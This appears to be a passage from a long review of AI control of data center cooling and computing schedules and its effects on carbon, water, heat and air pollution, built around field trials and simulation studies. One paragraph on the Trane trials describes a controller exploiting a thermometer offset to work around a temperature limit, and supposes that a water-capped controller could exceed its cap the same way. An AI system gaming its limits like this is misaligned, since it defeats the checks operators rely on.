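A scheduler that minimizes carbon chooses Arizona, which is the worst site for water by either measure. One that minimizes liters of water chooses California, where the job does almost 30 times as much weighted harm as in New England. With the combined objective, the scheduler chooses Arizona if α is below about 0.01 and New England if it is above. At that threshold, a kilogram of carbon dioxide counts as much as 100 weighted liters.

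Arizona's carbon advantage may not be real, because Talukder and colleagues use the average water and carbon intensity of each region's electricity, not the marginal values. Nuclear stations usually run at full output whatever the demand, so a different kind of power station would probably supply the electricity for an extra job.

The simulations used a 2023 record of Google searches, scaled to a 10-megawatt data center, and a scheduler that could move work among the five largest US markets. They compared running all work locally and immediately with minimizing carbon, liters of water, weighted water, or carbon and weighted water together. The combined objective cut weighted water and carbon by up to 25% each. When the scheduler could only delay jobs, minimizing liters was a reasonable substitute for minimizing weighted water. When it could also move jobs between places, minimizing liters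 often increased weighted water, because it sent jobs to sites that evaporated little water but got their power from water-stressed regions.

Talukder and colleagues point out that changing α would trace the whole trade-off between carbon and water, but their published results compare only the separate objectives and one combined version. The results therefore don't show how much carbon emissions would rise with each further cut in water use. The 25% figures are upper limits, because the scheduler knows all future weather, demand and grid conditions.

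A controller can also use scarcity factors to choose between evaporative and dry cooling at a single data center. Suppose evaporative cooling consumes 1.5 liters of water per kilowatt-hour of computing, and dry cooling raises PUE from 1.2 to 1.5. If power stations consume 1.8 liters per kilowatt-hour, dry cooling saves 1.5 liters at the data center and adds 0.54 liters at the power stations. It increases scarcity-weighted water use only if water is at least 2.8 times as scarce at the power stations as at the data center. Talukder and colleagues found that at a PUE of 1.5, dry cooling reduced the volume of water used in many markets but could still increase scarcity-weighted use where the electricity came from water-stressed regions. The controller also needs local figures for power stations. The water that nuclear power consumes per kilowatt-hour varies 15-fold between US regions, so a national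 average can be badly wrong.

The factors have two limitations. About 30% of the data centers reach the maximum factor of 100 in at least one month, and at that point a worsening drought no longer affects the schedule. The factors are also fixed inputs, so a scheduler can move any amount of work into a wet county without making water there any scarcer in the model. The model therefore misses the combined effect of many jobs that each look harmless, as in the example of ten plants on one stream.

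### Choosing the weights

Any reward that adds carbon, water and cost needs weights to convert them into a common unit. *Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Carbon-Aware AI Data Centers* (Lee, Prabawa and colleagues, 2026) simulates three AI data centers on a small power network. One controller divides the jobs among the sites. A second layer, with one controller at each site, decides when to run training jobs, how many GPUs to use and how cold to keep the supply air. They share a reward for work done, minus penalties for electricity cost, carbon, dropped training jobs and dropped user requests. The researchers suggest choosing the five weights through preliminary experiments.

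The carbon weight divided by the cost weight works as a carbon price. Suppose a job can run on electricity that costs $0.10 per kilowatt-hour and emits 0.42 kg of carbon dioxide, or on electricity that costs $0.03 and emits 0.84 kg. These values are within the simulation's ranges. The cleaner electricity costs 7 cents more per kilowatt-hour and avoids 0.42 kg, so the controller chooses it only if the carbon price is above $167 per tonne.

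Designers can set this price without noticing. *DCcluster-Opt* gives electricity cost a larger weight (0.5) than carbon (0.3) in the scheduler's reward, but the published settings first divide dollars by 100,000 and kilograms of carbon dioxide by 10. Emitting one kilogram therefore lowers the reward as much as spending $6,000 on electricity, which amounts to a carbon price of $6 million per tonne. Electricity cost has practically no influence on this scheduler, and its low bills are mostly a by-product of saving carbon and energy.

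Lee and colleagues also trained their controllers with carbon removed from the objective. With their preferred learning method, a simulated day turned out as follows:

| | Without carbon | With carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide | 12.09 tonnes | 9.77 tonnes |
| Electricity cost | $2,555 | $2,085 |
| Average work rate (trillion operations per second) | 70.7 million | 65.7 million |
| Dropped jobs | 45 | 419 |
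| PUE | 1.39 | 1.08 |

Including carbon in the objective cut emissions by 19%, but the controllers did 7% less work and dropped nine times as many jobs. Their electricity was only about 1% cleaner per kilowatt-hour, so nearly all of the reduction came from using less electricity. With two of the other three learning methods, including carbon reduced work by a larger percentage than it reduced emissions.

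The lower cost is harder to explain. More efficient cooling saves money as well as carbon, so an objective that counted only electricity cost already rewarded it. The PUE of 1.39 suggests that the controllers trained on that objective had not learned to cool efficiently. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of the weight with differences in how well the controllers learned. Fixed caps on water or emissions would avoid some of these conversions, although someone would still have to choose the caps.

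### Effects outside the model

A simulator can run the same month twice, with identical weather and jobs, and change only the controller. The difference between the runs is the controller's effect within the model, and nobody can observe that effect directly in a real plant. Simulation is therefore well suited to finding which flows trade off against each other, as long as the model represents those flows realistically.

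| Controller | Flows in the reward | Flows calculated but not rewarded |
|---|---|---|
| LC-Opt | Tower power | Evaporation, carbon |
| Cooling controller trained in SustainDC | Total power | On-site water, carbon |
| DCcluster-Opt scheduler | Carbon | On-site water |
| Talukder and colleagues | Carbon, on-site water, power station water | None |
| Lee and colleagues | Carbon | None |

None of these rewards includes noise, blowdown, generator exhaust or biodiversity. If the model leaves out a flow altogether, the simulation shows no effect on it, whichever controller is used. Without noise in the model, for example, a run with loud fans all night differs from a quiet one only in its electricity bill.

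Naug and colleagues plan to move their controllers from the simulator to a small physical test rig, and then to a real data center in "shadow mode", where the controller would receive live sensor data and calculate settings while the existing system kept running the plant. Operators could see how often the new controller would have chosen more evaporation, but they could not measure the effect on a river, because the plant would never carry out those choices.

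## Field trials of AI control in real cooling plants

In a field trial, a new controller's choices take effect in a real plant, so researchers can measure the electricity and water the plant uses as a result. How much they can learn about the controller depends on how they estimate what the old one would have done under the same weather and computing load.

### Google's data centers

In 2016 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, announced in *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* that machine learning had sharply cut cooling energy at a Google data center. Engineers had trained neural networks on the site's sensor records to predict its PUE. The system recommended settings to lower PUE, and other networks predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour to check that those settings would keep the plant within its limits. Human operators reviewed and carried out the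 recommendations.

The 40% saving applies only to cooling energy. DeepMind equates it to a 15% cut in PUE overhead, which is the energy a facility uses beyond what its computers use. At a site with a PUE of 1.2, that would lower PUE to 1.17 and total electricity use by 2.5%. The published evidence is a graph of one "typical day" on which engineers turned the recommendations on and later off. The announcement describes the saving both as "up to" 40% and as consistently 40%, and doesn't give the number of days tested.

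Operators found the AI's recommendations laborious to carry out, so Google let a successor system run the cooling itself. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) explains that the system reads thousands of sensors every five minutes, predicts how much energy different combinations of settings would use, and chooses the combination that would use the least energy while satisfying a list of safety constraints. It discards any action whose result it can't predict confidently, and the data center's own control system checks each instruction again. If the AI breaks a constraint, the plant automatically switches to a neutral state. Operators can also return the plant to its ordinary rules at any time.

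These checks could enforce a cap on water use as easily as a temperature limit, but Gamble and Gao don't mention one. They report energy savings of around 30%, up from 12% at launch nine months earlier. The savings are measured as energy per unit of cooling, compared with the plants' historical performance. Their graph uses a trailing twelve-month figure, which should remove some of the seasonal effect. However, if Google also repaired a chiller or changed the servers during that time, any effect on efficiency would be counted as the AI's.

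### Taking turns on the same plant

The best-designed comparison comes from two sites that are not data centers. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes trials that DeepMind and Google ran with Trane Technologies, which supplies building management systems. One plant cooled several university buildings, and the other cooled a complex with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic.

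The AI's only objective was to minimize the plant's energy use. Every five minutes it generated up to 100,000 combinations of 12 settings, all within 59 limits on its actions. It then discarded combinations that it predicted would break any of 24 limits on sensor readings, such as water temperatures. It usually chose the remaining combination with the lowest predicted energy use, but 5% of the time it tried a promising one with a less certain prediction, to learn from the result.

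At each site, the AI and the old controller ran the plant on alternate days for three months. This kept the building and equipment the same and gave both controllers similar weather. Because a week has an odd number of days, each controller ran on every day of the week about equally often. The researchers left out the first two hours after each handover, when the previous controller's choices could still affect the plant. They then compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads.

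An example with made-up figures shows why the last step matters:

| Energy used per hour | Old controller | AI | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild hours | 1.00 MWh | 0.85 MWh | 15% |
| Hot hours | 2.00 MWh | 1.90 MWh | 5% |

Suppose 60% of the AI's hours happened to be hot, compared with 40% of the old controller's. The AI would then average 1.48 MWh an hour and the old controller 1.40, so the AI would appear to use 6% more energy. Comparing the two controllers under similar conditions shows that the AI saves 15% in mild hours and 5% in hot hours. Half the trial's hours were mild and half were hot, so the average saving is 10%.

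The trials found savings of about 9% at one site and 13% at the other. Engineers had tuned the old controllers beforehand, so Luo and colleagues expect larger savings at an average plant. The AI saved less in hot weather and under heavy loads, probably because it has fewer choices when equipment is near its maximum capacity. The trials took place between the hottest and coldest seasons, so the percentages may not hold for a whole year.

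The old system ran the plant at first, and an operator had to flip a switch to let the AI take over. Control returned to the old system automatically if the AI broke a limit by more than a tolerated amount or failed to produce an action. Either company could also turn the AI off.

Writing the limits was one of the harder parts of the project. Luo and colleagues found that facility managers could easily recognize a violation but struggled to list every limit in advance. Some limits contradicted one another and left the AI with no permitted action. These managers knew their pumps and chillers well, and would probably find it even harder to write limits that protect a stream they don't manage.

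The AI also learned to compensate for an inaccurate thermometer. One chiller's own sensor read 2 °F higher than the sensor used to enforce a 45 °F limit, so the AI set that chiller to 47 °F, and the enforcing sensor read 45 °F. This was harmless and saved energy. But if a meter under-reported water use, a controller with a water cap could learn to exceed the cap in the same way.

Researchers could use alternating days to measure evaporation as well as electricity by reading a water meter. But they couldn't measure most harm to a river this way, because if the AI drew too much water on Monday, fish might still be suffering on Tuesday, when the old controller was in charge. Leaving out the data from the two hours after a handover is enough for a cooling plant, but an ecosystem may take months to recover.

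### Fans and valves on the server floor

The Google and Trane systems controlled the equipment that makes chilled water. In other trials, AI controlled the units that use this water to cool the air around the servers.

Lazic, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Data center cooling using model-predictive control*, tested a controller that set fan speeds and water valves in a large Google data center. For three hours it made small random adjustments within a safe range, then used the results to fit a linear model of the server floor. Every 30 seconds it used the model to plan ahead and carried out only the first step of the plan. Its objective penalized fan and valve use as well as departures from the target temperatures and air pressures. To protect the equipment, the controller limited each setting and how fast it could change, but the paper describes no fallback controller.

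The researchers compared about a day of the new controller with a week of the old ones. They used only periods when conditions were close to their targets, and sorted the results by server load and the temperature of the incoming water. The new controller cut the dollar cost of cooling the floor by 6%, or by 9% when it directly regulated the air reaching the servers. With cool incoming water and a light load, however, the internal cost function it was minimizing was 12% higher than under the old controllers.

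Lazic and colleagues acknowledge that a precise estimate would need longer tests. In the paper's peer reviews, published by the conference NIPS (2018), one reviewer asked how hard it would be to keep the incoming water at the same temperature throughout the experiments to make them fairer. Daily alternation would also have helped with this.

*Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a longer trial, which took place in 2024 at a commercial data center in China, in two rooms of servers for a large video-sharing website. The controller was trained entirely on past records, 15 to 20 months for each room, so it never had to experiment on the plant. Training penalized fan power, valve opening and temperatures above set thresholds. The operator initially let the controller run only 4 of the 10 or 11 cooling units in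 a room, with the rest under conventional control, and later let it run all of them. Over more than 2,000 hours, the air supplied to the servers never exceeded the 25 °C limit.

The reported saving of 14–21% is in the energy the air units used per unit of server energy. It doesn't include the chillers, pumps or towers. In one room, the air units used 4.3 kilowatt-hours per 100 kilowatt-hours of computing under the old controllers and 3.4 when the AI ran all the units, so the 21% saving was about 0.9 kilowatt-hours per 100 of computing.

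Zhan and colleagues compared periods with similar server loads instead of alternating days. To assess full AI control, they compared autumn with the previous May. Their closest comparison, two days of the old controllers followed by three days of the AI, showed savings of 14–18%, though the AI controlled only some of the units.

### What happened to the water

The "water usage" in the Lazic paper is the chilled water flowing through the air units. This water returns to the chillers for reuse, so the figure doesn't measure how much water the data center took from its surroundings.

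Zhan and colleagues found that their AI tended to slow the fans and open the water valves slightly more, which could have shifted some energy use to the equipment that supplies the water. They checked the pump speed and the temperature of the incoming water before and after the AI took over, and neither changed noticeably. This suggests that higher energy use in that equipment did not offset the saving on the server floor, but they published no measurements of evaporation.

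The AI in the Trane trials sometimes made the cooling towers produce colder water, which used more energy at the towers but saved more at the chillers. The AI at the imaginary riverside data center did the same and evaporated more river water. At the real sites, water use could have risen or fallen, because towers that cool water further may evaporate more, but chillers that work less give the towers less heat to remove. Luo and colleagues report no figures for water use.

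Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) describes a pilot that measured water use as well as energy. The pilot began in 2021 in one of Meta's data center regions, where the buildings draw in outside air and spray water into it when it is too hot or too dry. Meta trained an AI in a simulator to save energy and water while keeping temperatures and air pressure within limits, then let it set the airflow directly. Meta says this cut fan energy by 20% and water use by 4% on average.

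The savings in fan energy and water are consistent. Because fan power rises with the cube of airflow, reducing airflow by only about 7% reduces fan energy by 20%. In hot or dry weather, cooling less air also takes less water, so Meta's goals of saving energy and saving water mostly didn't conflict. The result doesn't show what an AI would do in a plant where it could save electricity by evaporating more water.

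Meta illustrates the saving by plotting the AI's airflow alongside the airflow the old system would have chosen. Meta could still calculate the old system's choice while the AI was in control because it came from a simple formula. The same approach could provide a baseline for an impact penalty, at least for settings that follow simple rules.

### Comparing the reported savings

The savings are percentages of different things, and most come from companies that have an interest in reporting large ones:

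| Trial | Reported saving | Percentage of | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind, 2016 | 40% | Cooling energy | Hours with the AI's advice turned off |
| Gamble and Gao | About 30% | Energy per unit of cooling | Performance before AI control |
| Lazic and colleagues | 6–9% | Cost of cooling the server floor | One week of the old controllers |
| Luo and colleagues | 9% and 13% | Chiller plant energy | Alternate days, similar hours |
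| Zhan and colleagues | 14–21% | Air unit energy per unit of server energy | Other periods with similar loads |
| Meta | 20% | Supply fan energy | The old system's airflow |

Jadhav and Liu (2026), in *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center*, write that Google's 40% claim drew criticism for its lack of peer review and reproducibility. They cite Lazic and colleagues, but that paper contains no such criticism and mentions DeepMind's work as a demonstration that machine learning can improve PUE. They also say that the paper rigorously documented a 17.9% cost reduction. That figure matches the drop in the controller's internal cost function, which grows with the square of its settings. The largest saving in dollars was about half that percentage.

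The criticism is reasonable even though the citation is wrong. The 2016 announcement promised to publish details of the method later, but outsiders can't check the 40% figure from one day's graph. The Trane paper describes in detail an algorithm similar to the 2018 system, but its results come from other buildings.

Accounts also differ somewhat on whether Google's system used reinforcement learning, in which software learns from the results of its own actions. Gamble and Gao describe a system that predicts energy use and then picks the best permitted action, which sounds more like ordinary prediction. Luo and colleagues call their similar algorithm reinforcement learning because it retrains every day on the results of its own choices and sometimes experiments, though it looks only 15 minutes ahead. The short horizon and the energy-only objective matter more for side effects than whether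 the algorithm is called reinforcement learning.

A large saving may also mean that the old settings were poor. Jadhav and Liu modeled the cooling of the Frontier supercomputer using a year of its operating data, and found that its pumps moved 2.9 times as much water as safe cooling required. In their model, conventional optimization of the water flow alone saved 20% of the cooling system's energy. Adjusting the water temperature as well saved 28%, even with limits on how quickly the equipment could adjust. These savings are simulated, but they suggest that a plant like this could save a lot without a learned controller. The 9% and 13% savings in the Trane trials are more informative about AI because the engineers had already tuned the old controllers.

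### How many studies reach real equipment?

Only a minority of studies run trials like these. Ullah, Begum and Ullah (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers*, searched academic indexes and classified 63 papers. Of these, 28 mainly proposed a way to control cooling, schedule computing or shift work to cleaner electricity. Eighteen of the 28 tested their method only in simulation. Five used real equipment, three in production facilities and two on test rigs or in the field. The other five were analytical or measurement studies.

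None of the 28 counted water withdrawal or the emissions from making hardware, and none subtracted any rebound in computing. Nine of the 63 papers counted water, but they were about measuring or estimating resource use, not building controllers. Ullah and colleagues conclude that the researchers who measure these resources and those who build controllers form separate groups.

The sample is too small, and the papers were read too lightly, to support exact percentages. One person classified the papers from their abstracts, so a study that reported water only in its main text would count as not reporting it. Each of the 20 searches returned at most ten results. Ullah and colleagues estimate that the true share of simulation-only studies could be anywhere from 46% to 82%. The sample also leaves out newer work on water-aware scheduling, and a search of academic indexes would probably miss a company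 web page like Meta's. The count of zero for water therefore applies only to these 28 abstracts.

### Current use and environmental incidents

Operators' accounts show that AI has controlled cooling in real data centers without a person approving each action, but not how widely it is used as of late 2026. In 2018 Google reported that AI directly controlled cooling at "multiple" data centers, within a deliberately narrow range of settings. In September 2024 Meta was extending its airflow controller from a pilot to its existing data centers and planned to use the same method when designing new ones. Neither company said how many sites were involved. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, found that field uses of reinforcement learning are rare outside games, robotics and language model training, and that few have adequate documentation.

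In all these systems, people decide which settings the AI may change. Meta's AI sets only the airflow. The AI in China sent fan speeds and valve openings directly to the cooling units every five minutes, and the AI in the Trane trials could also choose how many pumps and cooling towers to run. None controlled the site's water supply or decided how much computing the site did.

None of the trial reports describes any environmental damage, but the researchers did not monitor rivers, wildlife or neighbors, so they would probably have missed any. The reports also can't establish whether an autonomous controller has caused damage elsewhere, because the researchers did not search regulators' enforcement records, court cases or incident databases.

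Even a thorough search could miss cases where the AI caused damage. If a plant discharged water that was too hot or too salty, a regulator would normally record a violation by the permit holder and might never ask which software had chosen the settings. To attribute the damage to the AI, investigators would need the plant's control logs and a good estimate of what the old controller would have done that day.

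## Measurements of heat, water, air and wildlife around operating data centers

The field trials of AI controllers did not include measurements outside the data center site. Other researchers have collected such data from satellites, car-mounted thermometers and water utilities' records. Their studies compare places with and without a data center, or before and after one opened, but don't consider which software ran the cooling, so they measure the effect of the facility rather than of its control software.

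### A claim of warming out to 10 kilometers

Researchers disagree about how far from a data center its heat is noticeable. Marinoni, Cambria and colleagues (2026) reported by far the widest effect in *The data heat island effect*. They used NASA satellite records of land surface temperature, meaning the temperature of the ground and rooftops, not the air, from 2004 to 2024. To avoid mistaking heat from cities for heat from data centers, they considered only sites outside dense urban areas. After they removed faulty records and outliers, more than 6,700 data points remained.

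For each site they calculated the temperature rise as

Δ = T₀ − (1/k) · (T₋₁ + T₋₂ + … + T₋ₖ)

Here T₀ is the average surface temperature in the month the data center began operating, T₋₁ is the average for the month before, and k is the number of earlier months in the comparison. Seasonal effects were removed first, because otherwise a site that opened in July would seem to have warmed just because of the season.

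With k set to 60 months (five years), the average rise was 2.07 °C, and individual sites ranged from 0.3 °C to 9.1 °C. The average rise was still 1 °C at 4.5 km, and Marinoni and colleagues detected some warming out to 10 km. They estimate that up to 343 million people live within 10 km of a data center.

### Comparison with control sites

The formula compares each site only with its own past. If the whole region had a hot, dry month when the data center opened, or a neighboring farmer had just cleared a field, the formula would attribute the resulting warming to the data center.

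Ecologists avoid this problem with a before-after-control-impact design. They measure the affected site and several similar, unaffected sites, both before and after the change, and calculate

effect = (site after − site before) − (controls after − controls before)

Suppose the ground at a site averages 24 °C before a data center opens and 26 °C afterward, while similar land 20 km away, used as a control, goes from 24.5 °C to 26 °C. Comparing the site with its own past gives a rise of 2 °C. Subtracting the 1.5 °C rise at the control site leaves 0.5 °C.

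What the measured effect includes depends on the control sites. If they are open fields, it includes the effect of the data center's roof and parking lots as well as the heat from its servers. Using new warehouses of similar size as controls leaves mostly the heat from the servers.

The satellite result may have another problem besides missing controls. The smallest rise at any site was 0.3 °C, so every data center in the sample appears to have warmed its surroundings. Weather alone often makes a month a degree or more cooler than average, so even if data centers do add 2 °C, some of the thousands of sites should have opened in a month cool enough to offset the warming.

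The timing is also odd. The average rise was 2.03 °C compared with the previous 12 months and 2.12 °C compared with the previous ten years, so almost all of it appeared abruptly around the opening date. Operators usually fill a data center with servers gradually, and builders finish the roof and paving before it opens. Neither should cause a jump in a single month, which suggests an error in the data or its processing.

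### Is there enough heat?

*Data centers face new scrutiny over heat island effect*, an Uptime Institute briefing (Judge, 2026), reports that most of the data centers in the sample are small, at around 10 to 20 megawatts, and predate the AI boom. A 15-megawatt site releases 15 million watts of heat, which averages about 0.05 watts per square meter over a circle with a radius of 10 km (314 million square meters).

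Ground at ordinary temperatures radiates about 5.4 watts per square meter more for each degree it warms. Even if all the data center's heat went into the ground and could leave only as radiation, it would warm the circle by an average of 0.009 °C. Keeping just the ground within 4.5 km one degree warmer would take at least 340 megawatts, or 23 times what the site releases, and more in practice because the wind would carry off much of the heat.

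Marinoni and colleagues also say that Aragón, a Spanish region with many data centers, warmed by about 2 °C while its neighbors did not. By the same calculation, warming all of Aragón's 47,700 or so square kilometers by 2 °C would take roughly 500 gigawatts, about ten times the average power use of all the world's data centers.

This objection weakens as data centers grow. A one-gigawatt campus would release 3.2 watts per square meter over the 10 km circle, enough to warm the ground by 0.6 °C if none of the heat blew away. This upper limit is no longer negligible.

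Judge argues that concrete roofs and parking lots, which absorb sunlight, could cause the whole rise without any waste heat. This might explain warming at the site but not several kilometers away. A site of 224 acres, the US average in 2024, covers only about 1.4% of the area within 4.5 km. Judge gives no measurements to support this explanation, and the Uptime Institute has an interest in playing down the heat because it sells certification, assessments and training to data center operators. Judge does accept that waste heat will matter more as data centers grow and install their own gas turbines.

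### Roofs near Tokyo and air in Phoenix

A study led by Jiawei Jing of the Makuhari Development Corporation used control sites. Harper (2026) summarizes it for the journal's publisher in *New Study Challenges Data Heat Island Claims Around Hyperscale Data Centres*. Jing's team examined 13 years of satellite images of 12 data centers near Tokyo, built between 2011 and 2025, and analyzed day and night separately. Waste heat is easier to detect at night, when the servers are still running but the sun is not heating the roofs.

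After a data center opened, the surface was 1.8–2.2 °C cooler by day because the roof reflected more sunlight than the cropland or open fields it replaced. At night, the temperature directly over the buildings barely changed, and warming across the whole cluster stayed below 0.3 °C. The daytime result contradicts both Judge's explanation and the 2 °C rise, at least for roofs this reflective.

The team also checked sites in dry and continental climates. The ground there did warm at night, but the warming began during construction, before the servers were installed, and matched the warming around developments such as warehouses. The team calculates that the regional warming reported earlier would require 6 to 43 times as much heat as the data centers can release.

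Satellites measure the temperature of the roof, however, not of the air that people downwind feel. Arizona State University's *Turning down the heat from data centers* (2026) describes a study that measured air temperature directly. From June to October 2025, David Sailor and two colleagues drove cars with fast-response thermometers around four data centers in the Phoenix area, ranging from a 36-megawatt building to a 169-megawatt campus. They used several cars to measure upwind and downwind temperatures at the same time, so a hot afternoon affected both readings equally.

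The air downwind was 1.3–1.6 °F (0.7–0.9 °C) warmer on average, and up to 4 °F (2.2 °C) warmer. The researchers detected the difference up to a third of a mile (about 500 meters) from the edge of the site.

This result is physically plausible, unlike the 10 km claim. In a breeze of 3 meters per second, 100 megawatts of heat would warm a stream of air 500 meters wide and 70 meters deep by about 0.8 °C. If the plume had spread to 2 km wide and 1 km deep 10 km downwind, the same heat would warm it by only about 0.01 °C. Jing's team likewise found that air could warm by up to 1 °C within a few hundred meters of concentrated vents in dry climates.

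| | Marinoni and colleagues | Jing's team | Arizona State University |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sites | Thousands worldwide | 12 near Tokyo | 4 near Phoenix |
| What they measured | Surface temperature | Surface temperature | Air temperature |
| Comparison | Same place, earlier | Control sites | Upwind, at the same moment |
| Average change | +2.07 °C | −1.8 to −2.2 °C by day, less than +0.3 °C at night | +0.7 to +0.9 °C |
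| Reach | 10 km | Several km, at night | About 500 m |

The Phoenix result comes from four sites in one hot, dry city during the warmer part of a single year. Air that crosses a site also picks up heat from its roof and parking lots, so some of the difference may not come from the servers. Driving a similar route around a large warehouse would show how much comes from the servers. Even one extra degree matters in Phoenix because people run their air conditioners harder, which releases more heat outdoors.

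All four sites rely mainly on air for cooling. A site that evaporated water would release much of its heat in water vapor, which warms the air only when it condenses, usually somewhere else. It would probably warm its neighborhood less but need more water from the local utility.

### Water on the hottest day

*Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) projects that US data centers will withdraw a total of 80 to 150 billion gallons of water in 2030 if they use as much water per unit of computing as in 2024. That would be about 0.6–1.1% of withdrawals by the country's public water systems. Their share of consumption would be higher, at 4–7%, because data centers evaporate about three-quarters of the water they take, while other customers consume about 12% of theirs.

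A water system has to meet demand on the hottest day of the year, and its treatment plant, pumps and pipes can deliver only a limited amount each day. A data center that uses 1 million liters every day and one that uses 5 million liters on each of 73 hot days, and none the rest of the year, both use 365 million liters a year. The second needs five times as much capacity, at a time when households and gardens are also using the most water. Storage tanks can help meet high demand for a few hours, but not through a heatwave that lasts weeks.

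Water engineers describe this pattern with a peaking factor, which is the highest daily use divided by average daily use. In the example, it is 1 for the steady data center and 5 for the seasonal one. Han and colleagues estimate that data centers typically have factors of 3 to 10, compared with 1.5 to 2.5 for other users taken together. Their evidence varies in quality:

| Location | Daily peaking factor | Basis |
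|---|---|---|
| Phoenix, one site with cooling towers | At least 2.2 | Monthly water use per kilowatt-hour |
| Iowa, one site that needs water mainly in summer | At least 6.5 | Monthly withdrawals |
| Prince William County, Virginia, data centers as a group | 10 | Daily measurements |
| Indiana, one planned site | At least 6.3 | Water allocation |
| Wisconsin, one planned site | Over 30 | Requested capacity |

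Only the Virginia figure in this table comes from daily measurements. For Phoenix and Iowa, Han and colleagues multiplied a monthly peaking factor by 1.5, the minimum commonly used in regulatory guidance. The figures for the planned sites may overstate actual peaks, because operators often reserve extra capacity for growth or extreme heat.

A high peaking factor is not harmful in itself. The Wisconsin site's factor is high mainly because its expected average use is low, at about 23,000 gallons a day. The site is in a cold climate and expects to need cooling water for at most 480 hours a year. If it also evaporated water all winter, its factor would fall, but the strain on the water system in July would be the same. A utility therefore needs to know the peak volume, which in this case is 700,000 gallons a day. WUE is an annual average, so it doesn't show the peak, and operators rarely publish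 peak volumes.

A data center with 100 megawatts of computing generally needs 0.5 to 2.5 million gallons a day of peak water capacity for evaporative cooling, and more in hot climates. Many US water systems have less than that to spare. In Newton County, Georgia, where a developer requested about 6 million gallons a day, a representative of the water authority said, "we just don't have the water." Rates there may rise by 33% over two years to pay for upgrades, compared with about 2% in a typical year. In Indiana, a site that plans to use 8 million gallons a day may not be able to run at full capacity until 2031, when its water supply is due to be ready.

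Han and colleagues estimate that US data centers will need 697 to 1,451 million gallons a day of new water capacity by 2030. They compare this with New York City's average supply of about 1,000 million. If water use per kilowatt-hour of computing fell by 10% a year, the data centers would need 227 to 604 million. These totals give a sense of scale, but water systems are local, so spare capacity in New York cannot supply a data center in Georgia.

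### Dry cooling and the summer grid

If a utility cannot supply the water, an operator can use dry cooling, which shifts the strain to the power grid. Han and colleagues cite companies' figures that evaporative cooling uses 25–35% less electricity than dry cooling, especially in hot weather. By those figures, a data center that draws 100 megawatts on a summer afternoon with evaporative cooling would draw 133 to 154 megawatts with dry cooling for the same computing. Many grids already reach peak demand on such afternoons because of air conditioning.

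These figures come from companies that have sought water for evaporative cooling. The upper one is also surprisingly high, because it would mean that a data center with a PUE of 1.1 when using evaporative cooling would have a PUE of 1.7 when dry. Annual differences are much smaller. In Nevada, one company's mostly dry data center has an average PUE 6–10% higher than one it cools by evaporation. But annual averages hide summer peaks in both electricity and water use.

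After such a switch to dry cooling, a water utility's records would show almost no water use by the data center. Han and colleagues call the water it would otherwise have used "unmet water demand" and object to treating it as water the data center never needed. Many data centers in Loudoun County, Virginia, use dry cooling, partly because modern servers tolerate warmer air. If they had all used evaporative cooling instead, they might have exhausted the utility's spare capacity on the hottest days.

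Han and colleagues suggest planning water and power together. A data center would use evaporative cooling when the grid is near its limit, and use surplus electricity for dry cooling when the water system is near its limit. This could work on many days, but a severe heatwave may strain both systems at once. The data center could then relieve both only by doing less computing or moving it elsewhere.

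A controller could make this choice only if it had data on the state of both systems. Akinade, Amanambu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop*, note that water utilities' control systems and data centers' cooling controllers keep their data separate. They also found no dataset that links a data center's demand for cooling water to live measurements of rivers, groundwater and the utility's capacity.

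### One data center's share of a utility or river

Akinade and colleagues propose an index of the burden on a host community that divides the water a data center evaporates on its peak day by the most the local utility can deliver in a day. If a data center withdraws 4 million liters on its peak day and evaporates 3 million, and the utility can deliver 10 million, the index is 30%.

Across ten US sites, the index ranges from 0.2% to 134%. A value above 100% means that the data center would evaporate more water than the utility could deliver, even with no other customers. The index understates the load on the pipes because it leaves out the water that the data center takes in and later discharges. In the example, the data center uses 40% of the utility's capacity.

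Akinade and colleagues also cite earlier work, led by Amanambu, that calculated a data center's withdrawal as a share of the river water available during a drought. For a standard 250-megawatt data center, with 30% of the flow reserved for the environment, the share is close to zero at The Dalles, Oregon, and 43% at Phoenix. A withdrawal of 14 million liters a day would take 0.05% of the available flow in the Missouri River, but 104% in Arizona's Salt River.

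Nobody has observed these effects. The researchers combined measured river flows with a hypothetical withdrawal, so the results show only where a data center could drain a river. Few US data centers draw directly on rivers. Most buy water from a public system, which may rely on a reservoir or groundwater, and the stream that loses water may be far from the data center.

The same work estimates that location affects the stress on a river about 4,900 times as much as cooling technology does. That ratio depends heavily on which rivers the researchers included, and the Columbia, which flows past The Dalles, is one of the largest in North America. Still, even the best cooling equipment cannot make a small desert river a suitable source for a very large data center.

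### Estimates of air pollution

Researchers usually estimate a data center's effect on air quality with models, because its pollution comes largely from distant power stations and mixes with pollution from traffic, factories and homes. They begin by multiplying electricity use by emission factors. Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid's factors, which assume no pollution controls, give these amounts for a data center that draws 100 megawatts:

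| Source of electricity | Hours a year | Nitrogen oxides |
|---|---|---|
| Gas-fired power station | 8,760 | 290 tonnes |
| Coal-fired power station | 8,760 | 3,800 tonnes |
| Backup diesel generators at full load | 20 | 30 tonnes |

In only 20 hours, the diesel generators emit about a tenth as much as the gas-fired station. Because they emit it close to the ground beside the data center, their share of the harm to neighbors could be much larger than their share of the emissions.

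Next, the researchers model where the wind carries the pollutants and how they react in the air. Nitrogen oxides and sulfur dioxide can form fine particles, which people may inhale hundreds of kilometers away. The researchers then multiply the increase in pollution by the number of people exposed and by a health risk taken from epidemiology. Finally, they assign a dollar value to each death or illness.

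Suppose generating a data center's electricity adds 0.01 micrograms of fine particles per cubic meter to the air that a million people breathe. If 8,000 of them die in an ordinary year, and each additional 10 micrograms per cubic meter raises the death rate by 6%, the pollution causes about 0.48 additional deaths a year. At $10 million per death, the annual cost is $4.8 million.

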